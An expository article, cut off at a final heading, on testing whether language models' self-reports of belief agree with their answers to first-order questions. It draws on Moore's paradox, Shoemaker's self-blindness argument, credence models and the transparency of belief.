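# Consistency between language models' self-reports of beliefs and their answers to first-order questions

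## What is compared when a model is asked what it believes

People can ask a large language model two kinds of question about the same claim. "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" is a first-order question, which is about the world. "Do you believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" is a belief question, which is about the model's own attitude, and the model's answer to it is a self-report of belief. Listeners expect a person's answers to both questions to match, and some philosophers have argued that a rational agent's answers have to. The way language models are built doesn't guarantee that their answers will match, so researchers have to test whether they do.

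The interest in comparing a model's self-reports with its first-order answers is mostly practical. Asking a model what it believes is the easiest way to find out, and the alternatives take much more work. To estimate a model's beliefs about 500 cases, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked it 16 different questions about each one. Reading a belief off the network's internal activity requires access to the network, which people outside the company that made it often lack. Smolin and Wilder also point out that deception depends on belief, so an evaluator who catches a model in a false statement cannot call it a lie without knowing whether the model believed it. The evaluator could ask the model, as one would ask a person, but this is worth doing only if the model's self-reports are reliable.

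### One proposition, two questions

Suppose a tester puts both questions about Canberra to a model, each in its own conversation. The first-order answer can be "Yes", "No" or some version of "I can't tell". The self-report, to keep things simple, is "Yes" or "No". Joined into a single statement, the possible combinations look like this:

| First-order answer | Self-report | The two as one statement | Verdict |
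|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "It is the capital, and I believe that it is." | Agree |
| No | No | "It is not the capital, and I don't believe that it is." | Agree |
| Yes | No | "It is the capital, but I don't believe that it is." | Clash |
| No | Yes | "It is not the capital, but I believe that it is." | Clash |
| Can't tell | No | "I can't tell whether it is, and I don't believe that it is." | Agree |
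| Can't tell | Yes | "I can't tell whether it is, but I believe that it is." | Unclear; people say this of a hunch |

Answering "No" to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" denies that Canberra is the capital, but answering "No" to "Do you believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" only denies that the model has that belief. The second denial would be true of someone who thinks the capital is Sydney and also of someone who has never heard of Australia. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to ask a further question, such as "Do you believe that Canberra is not the capital?"

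Published studies use several questions that resemble this pair and are easily confused. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) has a user state "I believe that X" and then ask "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whatever X is, so the question tests whether a model can keep track of someone else's belief even when that belief is false. Depending on the verb used, accuracy ranged from 50 points higher on true claims to 14 points higher on false ones. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) investigates what models believe about their own sentience with questions like "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" This is a first-order question about the model. The corresponding self-report question would be "Do you believe that you have subjective experiences?", and a model could in principle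 answer the two differently.

A single item can mix the two kinds of question. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026) asked models "Do you believe ghosts exist?" a hundred times. The question is about belief, but the answer options, which run from "Definitely does not exist" to "Definitely does exist", are about ghosts. This format makes sense if the two kinds of question are interchangeable, and a test of agreement has to check whether they are for a language model.

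### Moorean sentences

Philosophers knew of the clashing combinations long before language models existed. G. E. Moore discussed one, "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did," in a reply to critics printed in Schilpp's *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942). The sentence is absurd to say, even though it can be true, since people forget their trips to the cinema.

Moore's explanation relies on the difference between asserting something and implying it. Someone who says "I went to the pictures last Tuesday" implies that they believe it, but does not assert that they do. If they were also asserting the belief, then checking whether the assertion was true would require checking what they believed as well as whether they went, and it does not. Moore thought the implication comes from experience, because people who make such assertions believe them in the great majority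 of cases, even though lying is common. This regularity concerns human speakers and cannot simply be assumed to hold for language models, which make assertions while playing a character or writing an essay to order, and may or may not believe what they assert.

Two years later Moore gave a second example, "I believe that he has gone out, but he has not". Williams (2007), in *Moore's Paradoxes and Iterated Belief*, separates the two forms:

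- "p, and I don't believe that p", which denies a belief in p (the omissive form);
- "p, and I believe that not-p", which affirms a belief in the opposite (the commissive form).

Williams compares the difference between the two forms to that between an agnostic and an atheist, and shows that the two forms go wrong in different ways. Both arguments need only the premise that anyone who believes a conjunction believes each half of it. Someone who believes the omissive sentence, "p, and I don't believe p", therefore believes p, which makes the second half false, so the belief is false whenever anyone holds it. Someone who believes the commissive sentence, "p, and I believe not-p", also believes p. That belief can be true, but only if the person believes not-p as well and so holds two contradictory beliefs.

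Suppose a model answers "Yes, Canberra is the capital" and "No, I don't believe that it is", and its beliefs did not change in between. Either the self-report is false, or something other than belief produced the first answer. One of the two answers is therefore misleading, but the pair alone does not show which. The opposite pair ("No, it is not the capital", "Yes, I believe that it is") could also occur because the model holds contradictory beliefs and both answers are sincere.

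Páez (2020), in *Moore's Paradox and the Logic of Belief*, notes that small changes remove the absurdity of "It's raining but I don't believe it." "It's raining but he doesn't believe it", "It was raining but I didn't believe it" and "Suppose that it's raining but I don't believe it" are all fine. A belief question meant to produce this kind of clash must therefore ask the model about itself and about the present.

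Páez also uses some logic that helps to specify how much agreement one can demand. In this notation, Bp means "the agent believes that p". The sentence p ∧ ¬Bp is consistent, but the logician Jaakko Hintikka argued in 1962 that an agent cannot consistently believe it, because B(p ∧ ¬Bp) is a contradiction. An agent who believed the conjunction would believe both halves, so it would believe p (Bp) and also believe that it does not believe p (B¬Bp). Some axiom has to exclude that combination. Hintikka's logic has Bp → BBp, which means that whoever believes something also believes that they believe it. Páez thinks this is too strong, since someone can believe that it is raining without having any belief about their beliefs, and replaces it with the weaker Bp → ¬B¬Bp, which means that nobody who believes p believes that they don't believe it.

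The weaker axiom is enough to make the Moorean belief contradictory, and it is less demanding. A model that believes p but is unsure whether it believes p violates Hintikka's axiom but satisfies Páez's. A model that believes p and sincerely answers "No" when asked whether it believes p conflicts with both. People can do the same, however. Williams describes a man who sincerely denies believing that women are inferior, although everyone around him can see the belief in how he treats women. Williams counts this as a failure of introspection, a smaller fault than believing a Moorean sentence. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker used Moorean sentences to argue that a rational agent could not be entirely blind to its own beliefs.

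### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. A sampling program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls the draw. If the network gives token i the score s_i, then at temperature T its probability is

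P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

When the sampling temperature T is near 0, a model almost always outputs the highest-scoring token. At T = 1, the setting Smolin and Wilder used, it samples tokens according to the network's own probabilities, so a pair of answers can differ by chance alone. A model that gives "Yes" the same probability of 0.9 on both questions will still return one "Yes" and one "No" in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs.

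The probabilities depend on training. A network trained only to continue text from books and the web might follow "Do you believe in ghosts?" with another survey question. Developers train it further so that it replies as an assistant. Anthropic's developer documentation, for example, describes models trained on alternating user and assistant turns. Developers can also teach the model how to describe itself at this stage. A model trained to reply "As an AI, I don't have beliefs" may do so when asked what it believes about Canberra or anything else, while its first-order answers stay the same. A system prompt, text the developer places before the user's first message, can have the same effect if it forbids personal opinions.

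Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the answer depends partly on that text. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then split the run into separate continuations and compared the beliefs they elicited from each. Beliefs shifted meaningfully during deliberation, so two conversations that start from the same model can lead to different beliefs.

When a model is asked two questions in separate conversations, neither conversation has access to the other. OpenAI's documentation page *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's interface works the same way by default, so the programmer continues a conversation by sending the whole history again with every request. The two answers are therefore computed separately, unless the application carries notes from one conversation to the other, as some chat products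 do. The computations share only the network's weights (the numbers that training has fixed) and any system prompt the tester used in both, so agreement between the answers has to come from these. Within a single conversation, the network computes the second answer from text that includes the first, so the model can agree with itself just by matching its earlier answer.

Knowing about Moore's paradox could keep a model from saying "p, but I don't believe that" in one conversation, but it would be much less help if the two halves came up in separate conversations. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models statements by a fictional speaker called Robin, built from 200 propositions, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the Moorean sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than flat contradictions, which is also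 how people rank them. When Robin read the first half aloud from a school worksheet and added the second half as a comment, acceptance rose by an average of 53 points when the models reasoned in writing and 40 when they didn't, far more than for the control sentences. The judgments were therefore sensitive to whether Robin was asserting or reciting, but they did not fit the models' own account of what a speaker in Robin's position would say. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences.

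### Belief and credence

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs at all, but tests can use a working definition in which a belief that p is a state that guides a system's answers and choices as if p were true. This is close to ordinary philosophical usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude of taking something to be the case, without implying doubt, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that believing a claim typically disposes one to act as if it were true. The latter also notes that in conversation, "I believe that..." can signal either faith-like conviction or uncertainty, so a person asked whether they believe Canberra is Australia's capital could answer, "No, I don't believe it, I know it."

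The definition leaves open what the state is made of. The Stanford entry describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves in every way like his neighbours. Philosophers who identify belief with a pattern of dispositions will say that Rudolfo has beliefs whatever is inside his head. For representationalists, it depends on whether something in his head represents the relevant facts and plays the right role, but both sides can use behaviour as evidence.

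A single answer is weak evidence of what a model believes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) checks a model's false claim with a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes the claim or is merely stating it. If a model playing a flat-earther then plans flights over a globe, this test would indicate that it was merely stating that the Earth is flat. A model's silence is also weak evidence that it lacks a belief. The Stanford entry gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. Similarly, a model trained to avoid political opinions could fail to report a belief that still shapes its other answers.

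Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0, certainty that p is false, to 1, certainty that it is true. Smolin and Wilder treat a model's credence in each case as a hidden number z that they infer from its outputs. For a yes-or-no decision their rule is

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

When β is large, the model almost always says yes if its credence z is above some threshold and almost never if it is below; credence has no effect on the choice when β is near zero. The test is whether a z inferred from some outputs predicts the others. For highly capable models, the inferred z put outputs in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, but it did much less well for weaker models. The probabilities that capable models stated on request were also fairly good measurements of z. Those requests were about events in the world,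 such as whether a given player in a game was the werewolf, so the finding supports using first-order answers as a guide to belief more than it supports using self-reports.

Credences can also explain some conflicting answers without any failure of self-knowledge. A model with a credence of 0.6 in p may answer "Yes" when asked whether p is true, because that answer is more likely to be correct, and "No" when asked whether it believes p, because "believes" suggests more confidence than 0.6. This explanation does not apply to the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, since the model's credence in it should be close to 1.

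## The argument that a rational agent cannot be blind to its own beliefs

Shoemaker argued against the view that introspection is an inner sense, which John Locke held in the seventeenth century and David Armstrong in the twentieth. On this view, a person detects that they are in pain, or that they believe it is raining, much as they see that a wall is red.

People can lose their sight, so if introspection is a sense, it should be possible to lose that as well. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Self-Blindness?*, notes that the loss could be total or could affect only one kind of state, such as beliefs. Shoemaker called this condition self-blindness and argued that a rational person could not have it. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a seminar handout, gives the strategy in three lines, which amount to this:

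1. If introspection works like perception, self-blindness is conceivable.
2. Self-blindness is not conceivable.
3. So introspection does not work like perception.

The first line depends on what it means for introspection to work like perception. In *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, Parrott (2017) says Shoemaker had two conditions in mind. Mental states cause our beliefs about them, and they exist whether or not we know about them or have any means of knowing about them. Mountains meet both conditions, since they cause us to see them and would still exist if nobody could see. The second condition matters most for the argument, because if beliefs are as independent of introspection as mountains are of eyesight, a creature could have plenty of beliefs and no introspection.

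In *On knowing one's own mind* (1996), a reprint of a 1988 paper, Shoemaker defended a necessary connection between having beliefs, being rational and knowing what one believes. This claim is more limited than the Cartesian doctrine described at the start of the paper, that every mind has privileged access to its own contents. Critics of that doctrine deny both that this access is infallible and that a mental state is by nature known to the person who has it. Shoemaker accepted that people can be in a mental state without knowing it.

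### What a self-blind person keeps

A person is self-blind about beliefs if they have beliefs and the concept of belief, but no introspective access to what they believe. They are still intelligent and rational, and they can still learn about their beliefs in any way that other people could, such as by watching what they do or studying their brain. Parrott compares them to a colour-blind person who learns about colours from a book.

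Everyone uses the outside method now and then. In one of Parrott's examples, a man notices that he walks home fast, keeps looking over his shoulder and checks his locks more often than he did anywhere else he has lived. He concludes that he believes his neighbourhood is unsafe. A self-blind person would have to discover all their beliefs this way, including the belief that it is raining.

A self-blind person has the concept of belief but can tell what they believe only by noticing how they behave. This excludes a dog that expects its dinner but has no concept of belief, and a person who overlooks only a few of their beliefs. Schwitzgebel knows of no clear clinical case of self-blindness. We would expect this if Shoemaker is right that a rational agent cannot be self-blind, but also if people have an inner sense that is hard to damage.

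### The George argument

Shoemaker asks us to imagine George, who is as intelligent, rational and conceptually competent as anyone else, but self-blind. It seems that George should be easy to catch. Sooner or later he will look out of the window, consider his own behaviour and announce, "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is." Shoemaker argues that he won't. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, set out the argument in six steps, which in outline are:

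1. George sees that there is something wrong with "p, but I don't believe that p".
2. Because he is rational, he avoids saying such things.
3. He also sees that "p?" and "Do you believe that p?" call for the same answer.
4. If he carries on like this, nothing he says or does will show that he lacks ordinary self-knowledge.
5. But if George is self-blind all the same, how can we be sure that everyone else isn't?
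6. It is better to conclude that George is impossible.

George can take the first step without knowing anything about his own beliefs. He needs only Moore's point about what an assertion implies, which Shoemaker, in *Moore's paradox and self-knowledge* (1996), calls a natural first move. George can work out Moore's point from what assertion and belief are, much as he could work out that a bachelor has no wife.

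The third step is that George can answer whether he believes something by considering whether it is true, which connects the two questions used in a test of agreement. Parrott thinks this follows from having the concept of belief, since part of having that concept is understanding that beliefs are supposed to respond to the truth. When someone asks George whether he believes that it is raining, he can therefore consider the weather, decide that it is raining and say "Yes". He gives the same answer as a person with an inner sense, without having to consult one. Gareth Evans and Alex Byrne made this move from the world to the belief central to their accounts of self-knowledge.

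The fourth step covers everything else George might say about his beliefs. He can use "I believe" to hedge, as in Parrott's example of someone who has lost their keys and says, on a hunch, "I believe the keys are in my office." He can also volunteer what he believes. Suppose George and a friend are walking to a village and George takes it to be true that the bridge ahead is closed. It makes sense for anyone to act on a truth, so he plans to take the other road, as someone who believed the bridge was closed would. His friend would find it useful to know what he is going to act on, so he says, "I believe the bridge is closed." Shoemaker called this kind of reasoning a "zany argument". He thought it showed that first-order beliefs, together with intelligence, rationality and concepts, are enough to explain the behaviour we treat as evidence of self-knowledge, though he did not think people normally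 reason this way.

### Whether changing one's mind requires self-knowledge

Shoemaker also had an argument that does not depend on what George says. Rational people revise their beliefs when they find a conflict among them, and he thought they could not do this without knowing what they believe. In his example, someone believes P and that if P then Q, and then finds evidence that Q is false. To recognize that they have a problem, this person has to see that the three propositions are inconsistent and also be aware that they believe them, or at least have some reason to.

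Fricke (2018), in *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*, replies that reasons are all the person needs. Someone with good reasons to accept each of three propositions that can't all be true can see that something has gone wrong without thinking about themselves. A person who expects to find a key in the drawer and finds the drawer empty simply stops believing that the key is there. Shoemaker accepted that some revision is automatic in this way, but insisted that self-knowledge is necessary when revision requires an investigation, with experiments to run and data to collect. Fricke answers that scientists keep track of what they know and suspect in notes and publications, and reading those is not introspection. George could keep a notebook too, so Shoemaker's second argument does not rule him out.

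### Belief as a part of self-knowledge

In a 2009 paper, Shoemaker argued that self-blindness is impossible because knowing what one believes is not a matter of one mental state detecting another. According to the MIT handout's summary of his view, believing that p involves a tendency to reason and act on the assumption that p whenever it becomes relevant. In someone who is rational and has the concept of belief, this first-order belief already amounts to a standing belief that they believe p. The second-order belief has the first-order belief as a part and cannot exist without it.

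In lectures published in 1994, Shoemaker had described how this might work physically. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) explains the two terms he added. The core realization of a belief is the physical state that comes and goes with the belief. The total realization is that state plus all the surrounding facts that allow it to play its causal role. He suggested that the belief that p and the belief that one believes p have the same core realization, and that the total realization of the first is a proper part of the total realization of the second. On this picture, the brain state that makes George believe it is raining also makes him believe that he believes it, provided the rest of his brain gives him the necessary rationality and concepts.

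On this view, nobody can falsely believe that they believe something, a surprising consequence noted in the MIT handout. Shoemaker held that anyone who seems to do so actually has contradictory beliefs. A person who sincerely answers "No, Canberra is not the capital" and "Yes, I believe that it is" would have to believe both that it is and that it isn't.

Shoemaker's view allows the opposite error, having a belief without realising it, but only when something interferes. Parrott gives the example of an academic who believes that degrees from their own university are far superior, but who fails to notice this belief even after being asked and considering the matter carefully. Shoemaker could say that the academic is not fully rational, or that self-deception has interfered. Parrott thinks a simple causal explanation is better: people are disposed to form beliefs about their beliefs, but tiredness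 or distraction can stop them. That explanation is harder to give if the second-order belief comes automatically with the first-order one.

Schwitzgebel is usually pessimistic about introspection but has some sympathy with Shoemaker about belief. He identifies belief with a pattern of dispositions, including the disposition to say that one believes something without first observing oneself. A person with the concept of belief who could never do this would be defective as a believer, not just as an observer of their beliefs. But a defective believer is still a believer, so this does not show that George is impossible.

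### When the weather and George's behaviour point different ways

Shoemaker himself considered an objection to the George argument. George might have excellent evidence that it is raining and also excellent evidence, from his own behaviour, that he doesn't believe it. He would know that he should not say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", yet his evidence would support it. A normal person would never be in this position, so George's puzzlement would reveal that he is blind to his own beliefs.

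Shoemaker replied that the case is contradictory, because evidence about what George believes about the weather has to include his evidence about the weather. If that evidence clearly supports the claim that it is raining, the evidence about George can't clearly support the claim that he doesn't believe it is raining.

Byrne and Paul test this reply with an example. The cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, but George is leaving without an umbrella, carrying important papers that the rain would ruin. Anyone who saw only how he was leaving would conclude that he doesn't believe it is raining. As Shoemaker said, an observer who also knew that George had the evidence of the cat and the forecast would look for another explanation, perhaps that he couldn't find his umbrella. But to have the wet cat as evidence, George must at least believe that the cat came in wet. To add "I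 have evidence of rain" to what he knows about himself, he would therefore have to know one of his own beliefs, so Shoemaker's reply gives him some of the self-knowledge he is supposed to lack.

George could perhaps get this information the way an observer would. Anyone in the kitchen could have watched him dry the cat, and he can remember doing it. This would spare him the puzzlement in many everyday cases, but not all, since people also reach conclusions by thinking silently about things they learned long ago, which an observer can't see. Conflicts between the two bodies of evidence may be rare, but Shoemaker's argument requires them to be impossible.

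### Exams and umbrellas

Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, accepts that George would avoid Moorean sentences but argues that he would give himself away elsewhere. The argument starts with why George avoids them. Imagine a true-or-false exam on which one gains b points for marking a true statement as true and loses c points for marking a false one. Marking a statement pays on average only if its probability of being true is above

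c / (b + c).

If the penalty is nine times the bonus, this threshold is 0.9. Ordinary assertion is similar, because saying something false does much more harm than saying something true does good. Now suppose the statement is "It will rain, but I, George, don't believe that it will rain." Only someone confident of rain would mark it, so George's marking it would be strong evidence that he believes it will rain and that the second half is false. George can see this, so he doesn't mark it. He doesn't need to know what he believes to decide this. It might even be rational for him to believe the statement, but it would be irrational to mark it.

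This explanation does not apply when the two halves of the conjunction are presented separately. In a case that Barnett calls George's Exam, George answers in permanent marker. The first statement is that he does not believe, right now, that it will rain, and a later one is that it will rain. George believes that it will rain because the meteorological evidence is strong, but his behaviour suggests that he doesn't, perhaps because he left his umbrella at home. He marks the first statement as true, and later the second. Neither answer undermines itself as marking the conjunction true would. George wants his answers to match, and he thinks that they do, because he is wrong about what he believes.

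A defender of Shoemaker can point to the third step of the argument. George knows that the belief question and the first-order question call for the same answer, so he should ignore the umbrella, consider the weather and leave the first statement unmarked. His answers match if he does this, but they don't if he treats the question of what he believes like any other question of fact and goes by the evidence about himself. It isn't obvious that rationality alone favours the first method, since following the evidence is usually rational. The third step therefore needs a reason why George may answer a question about himself by considering the weather.

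Barnett's other cases involve lower stakes. When the penalty on the exam is only as large as the bonus, the threshold drops to 0.5. Marking the Moorean sentence is then weak evidence of belief, and George may well mark even that sentence. In another case, a vendor's only remaining umbrella opens if the renter did not believe, when renting it, that it would rain. George's behaviour suggests to him that he is unsure about the weather, so he rents it. Someone who knew that they expected rain would not rent it. In Barnett's view, self-knowledge affects what people do, and George would not behave like everyone else.

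### Whether George is faking

Suppose Barnett is wrong and George does behave like everyone else. Byrne and Paul ask why this would mean that he has self-knowledge, when Shoemaker may only have described a way to fake it. Barnett attributes a similar objection to the philosopher Amy Kind: only behaviourists think that two agents who behave alike must be alike mentally, and Shoemaker was not one.

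Parrott thinks this misses the point, because Shoemaker did not infer self-knowledge from George's outward behaviour alone. George reasons from what he takes to be true to what he should say and do, and this often leads him to state his beliefs correctly. A parrot that had learned to say "I believe that it is raining" would not be reasoning this way. The MIT handout gives reasons for doubt. It quotes Shoemaker as tempted to say that a creature knows what it believes if everything is as if it does. It then notes that people sometimes make up explanations of themselves without realising it, and that listeners habitually accept what others say about their own minds. Both could make someone seem to have self-knowledge when they don't.

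Byrne and Paul next object that even if George has genuine self-knowledge, his case may show nothing about other people, who might have an inner sense and use George's kind of reasoning only as a backup. They compare George to people with red-green colour blindness, who use other cues so successfully that they often don't know about their condition until they take a special test. Colour blindness was discovered only in 1798. Their ability to get by without red-green colour vision does not show that everyone else lacks it too.

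Shoemaker answered that if rational creatures could do everything we do without an inner sense, it would be bizarre for evolution to have added one "whose impact on behavior is completely redundant". Barnett agrees that such a faculty would be "mildly fishy", but he takes this as a reason to think that self-knowledge does affect behaviour. Shoemaker's answer also assumes that an inner sense would bring no advantage. It might be much faster than the reasoning about the bridge, and then it wouldn't be bizarre to have both. And even if the evolutionary argument shows that an inner sense is improbable, it doesn't show that George is inconceivable.

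Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. A self-blind person lacks introspective awareness by definition, but may still know what they believe in other ways. Showing that George knows his beliefs is therefore not enough to show that he isn't self-blind. Kind adds that Shoemaker overlooks outside evidence available to George that can account for how he handles Moorean sentences. The MIT handout similarly concludes that if George can match a normal person by using public evidence, then perhaps nobody needs a special method to know what they believe. Kind's article and a critical paper on self-blindness by Charles Siewert, also from 2003, prompted Schwitzgebel's post.

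### Whether the connection comes from belief or from rationality

Parrott is prepared to grant that George is impossible, but he disagrees with Shoemaker about why. Shoemaker concluded that a belief and the knowledge of it are not wholly separate, but that follows only if the impossibility comes from the nature of belief. It could also come from the other conditions that George has to meet.

Shoemaker claims that, necessarily, anyone who has beliefs and the concept of belief has introspective access to their beliefs. *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* uses lifespans to illustrate a problem with this claim. Necessarily, any human who is short-lived by our standards lives for less than 120 years. The necessity comes entirely from the words "short-lived by our standards", so it does not show that anything about being human prevents people from living to 200. Similarly,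 perhaps nobody counts as having the concept of belief unless they have introspective access to their beliefs. Shoemaker's claim would then be true but have nothing to do with what beliefs are.

Parrott bases the argument on rationality instead. A rational person who says "I believe that my neighbourhood is unsafe" takes this belief to depend on reasons for thinking the neighbourhood is unsafe. Constantly checking the locks is good evidence that someone has the belief, but not that there is any crime. Someone who learned about all their beliefs from evidence like this would always have to allow that what they believe might differ from what they would conclude if they considered the question now. A rational person's judgments have to affect their beliefs more directly than that, so a rational person needs a way of knowing their beliefs that doesn't rely on evidence from their behaviour. The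 argument doesn't require the belief and the knowledge of it to be the same state, or one to be part of the other.

The two explanations differ on agents who are less than fully rational. If Parrott is right, a creature with ordinary beliefs could know little about them because its rationality is limited. Shoemaker can allow this too, since on his view the second-order belief also requires rationality, but he has to treat every such case as a breakdown of a connection that would otherwise hold necessarily.

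### Ideal thinkers and actual ones

All of these arguments are about highly rational thinkers. Declan Smithies has argued that Moorean beliefs are always irrational and that the best explanation is that ideally rational thinkers know all their beliefs. In *Self-Knowledge and Ideal Rationality*, Gertler argues that even if this were sound, it would tell us very little about thinkers like us. She holds that people at least sometimes, and perhaps always, know their beliefs by inference from evidence, which can mislead anyone, however rational they are. If ideal thinkers are never wrong about their beliefs, they must know them in some other way, so an account of their self-knowledge would not explain ours.

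Gertler's second doubt is about Smithies's definition of belief, on which believing p is being disposed to judge that p when one considers the question. On a more usual definition, a believer is also disposed to act, reason and feel as if p were true. Ideal thinkers might always have these dispositions together, but people often have some without the others. For example, someone may judge that men and women are equally effective leaders but not act accordingly. On the more usual definition, then, knowing what one is disposed to judge would not be enough to know what one believes.

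One reply to the first doubt is that a standard can apply to thinkers who fail to meet it. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, yet most philosophers still think that rationality has something to do with logic. Barnett makes this comparison, although he rejects the idea that rationality requires self-knowledge. If several psychologists tell someone that they don't really believe their mother loves them, that person may be right to start doubting that they believe it. But several logicians could shake a person's confidence in a valid proof in much the same way. Because the standard is idealised, though, we can't assume that any particular thinker, human or not, will meet it.

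### Three claims of different strength

Shoemaker's argument runs together three claims that a test of agreement has to keep apart:

- **Belief constitutes self-knowledge.** In a rational agent with the concept of belief, believing p already amounts to believing that one believes p.
- **Rationality guarantees self-knowledge.** A rational agent with the concept of belief knows what it believes, whatever the explanation may be.
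- **Rationality guarantees matching answers.** A rational agent with the concept of belief that answers sincerely gives the same answer to "Is it true that p?" and "Do you believe that p?"

The second claim also has weaker versions. Barnett distinguishes three possible requirements on someone who believes p: to know that they believe it, to believe that they believe it, and not to believe that they don't. The third corresponds to the axiom that Páez preferred to Hintikka's. Barnett concludes that none of the three follows from familiar requirements such as consistency, so anyone who wants to add one has to argue for it separately.

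| Objection | Belief constitutes self-knowledge | Rationality guarantees self-knowledge | Rationality guarantees matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about George can mislead him (Byrne and Paul, Barnett) | In doubt | In doubt | Survives if George answers by considering the weather |
| George may be faking (Byrne and Paul) | Loses its support | Loses its support | Survives |
| Reasoning may be a backup to an inner sense (Byrne and Paul) | Not shown for ordinary people | Survives | Survives |
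| George can know his beliefs from outside evidence (Kind) | Loses its support | Survives, but the knowledge need not be introspective | Survives |
| Rationality explains the connection (Parrott) | Loses its support | Survives | Survives |
| Actual thinkers are not ideal (Gertler) | Ideal thinkers only | Ideal thinkers only | Open for actual thinkers |

The third claim is the most defensible, partly because it is so modest. A person's answers can match even if he knows nothing about the belief in question. In a variation on Parrott's example, the neighbourhood really was dangerous and has slowly become safe. The man has noticed the change and says "No" when asked whether it is unsafe. He would presumably also say he doesn't believe it is unsafe. Yet he still glances over his shoulder and fits extra locks, and Parrott thinks he may still have the old belief.

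Mismatched answers are also inconclusive, because the agent may be irrational or insincere, or, as Barnett's exam suggests, the third claim may be false. A tester who asks a language model both questions, when the model may itself be a case of George, collects only its answers. The results therefore bear directly on the third claim, but they bear on the other two only with further evidence about how the model arrived at its answers.

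## How a question about belief becomes a question about truth

Shoemaker's George answers questions about his beliefs by considering the weather or the state of a bridge, and people who are not self-blind seem to do the same. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined someone asking him whether he thought there was going to be a third world war. He wrote that to answer, he would have to attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as he would if asked whether there will be a third world war. He would think about armies and governments rather than about himself. Philosophers call this feature of belief questions transparency, because one looks through the belief to what it is about.

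Evans said that one *must* answer this way, which is too strong. Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020), in *Eyes Directed Outward*, point out that a person can reply, with perfect self-knowledge, that they have never thought about the matter and have no view. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, describes someone who remembers telling a friend that morning that they feared a world war was close. The memory gives them some reason to think they believe it, without their having to consider world affairs again. Most philosophers accept a weaker claim, that people can generally find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true.

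If this is right, it could explain why people know their own beliefs better than they know anyone else's (privileged access), and why they learn their own beliefs by a method they can't use on other people (peculiar access). *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) counts accounts based on transparency among the more promising explanations of both.

### Why the weather should settle anything about a mind

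Rain falls whether or not anyone believes that it is falling, so "it is raining" looks like very poor evidence for "I believe that it is raining". Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), writes the step out as an argument, following the philosopher André Gallois:

p
Therefore, I believe that p.

The argument isn't valid, since the premise can be true and the conclusion false. The premise doesn't make the conclusion likely either, because there are countless truths about which a person has no belief. According to Conlan and colleagues, Boyle called the inference "mad".

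The puzzle is harder when the belief is false and unjustified. In an example Byrne takes from Gallois, a man believes that he will meet a beautiful stranger because his fortune-teller says so. The belief is false and he has no good reason for it, yet he knows that he has it in the same way he knows his other beliefs. If he inferred that he has this belief from the premise "I will meet a beautiful stranger", he gained knowledge from a false and unjustified premise.

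### Moran: answering is making up one's mind

Richard Moran's solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of question about oneself. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, Moran (2004) calls "What is it that I feel about him?" a theoretical question, because one answers it by discovering an existing feeling. "What do I think about the chances of getting there on time?" is deliberative, because one answers it by reaching a conclusion. Moran holds that people can also treat "Do you believe that p?" as a deliberative question. They weigh the reasons for and against p, and so make up their minds. The weather is therefore relevant to a question about a person's belief about the weather, because the person forms that belief by thinking about the weather. This also explains why the method fails for other people's beliefs, since one can't make up their minds for them.

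The solution works only if a person's reasons control what they believe. Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, says that someone may answer whether they believe p by considering p, insofar as they are entitled to assume that their reasons concerning p determine what they believe about it. He calls this capacity "partial, fragile, and imperfect". Moran therefore treats transparency as a standard that rational people try to meet, though logic does not guarantee that they will.

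Jane Heal objected that factors beyond our control largely form our minds for us. Moran agrees that we form most of our beliefs without deliberating. Someone who opens their eyes in the kitchen and sees cups on the table has no choice about believing that they are there. But if experimenters had told them that what they were about to see would be unreal, they might well not believe it, so even perceptual beliefs usually respond to reasons. Moran says he needs to claim only that people can sometimes settle what they believe by assessing the evidence.

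Byrne worries instead that people have often made up their minds long before anyone asks. A person who was asked in 2011 whether they believed Obama would be re-elected might have had to think about it, but if asked whether they believed he was born in Hawaii, they would simply have recalled that he was. They would still have been attending to Obama and not to themselves, but without deliberating. Likewise, anyone who learned the capitals at school can answer the question about Canberra from memory.

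### Byrne: a rule that cannot go wrong

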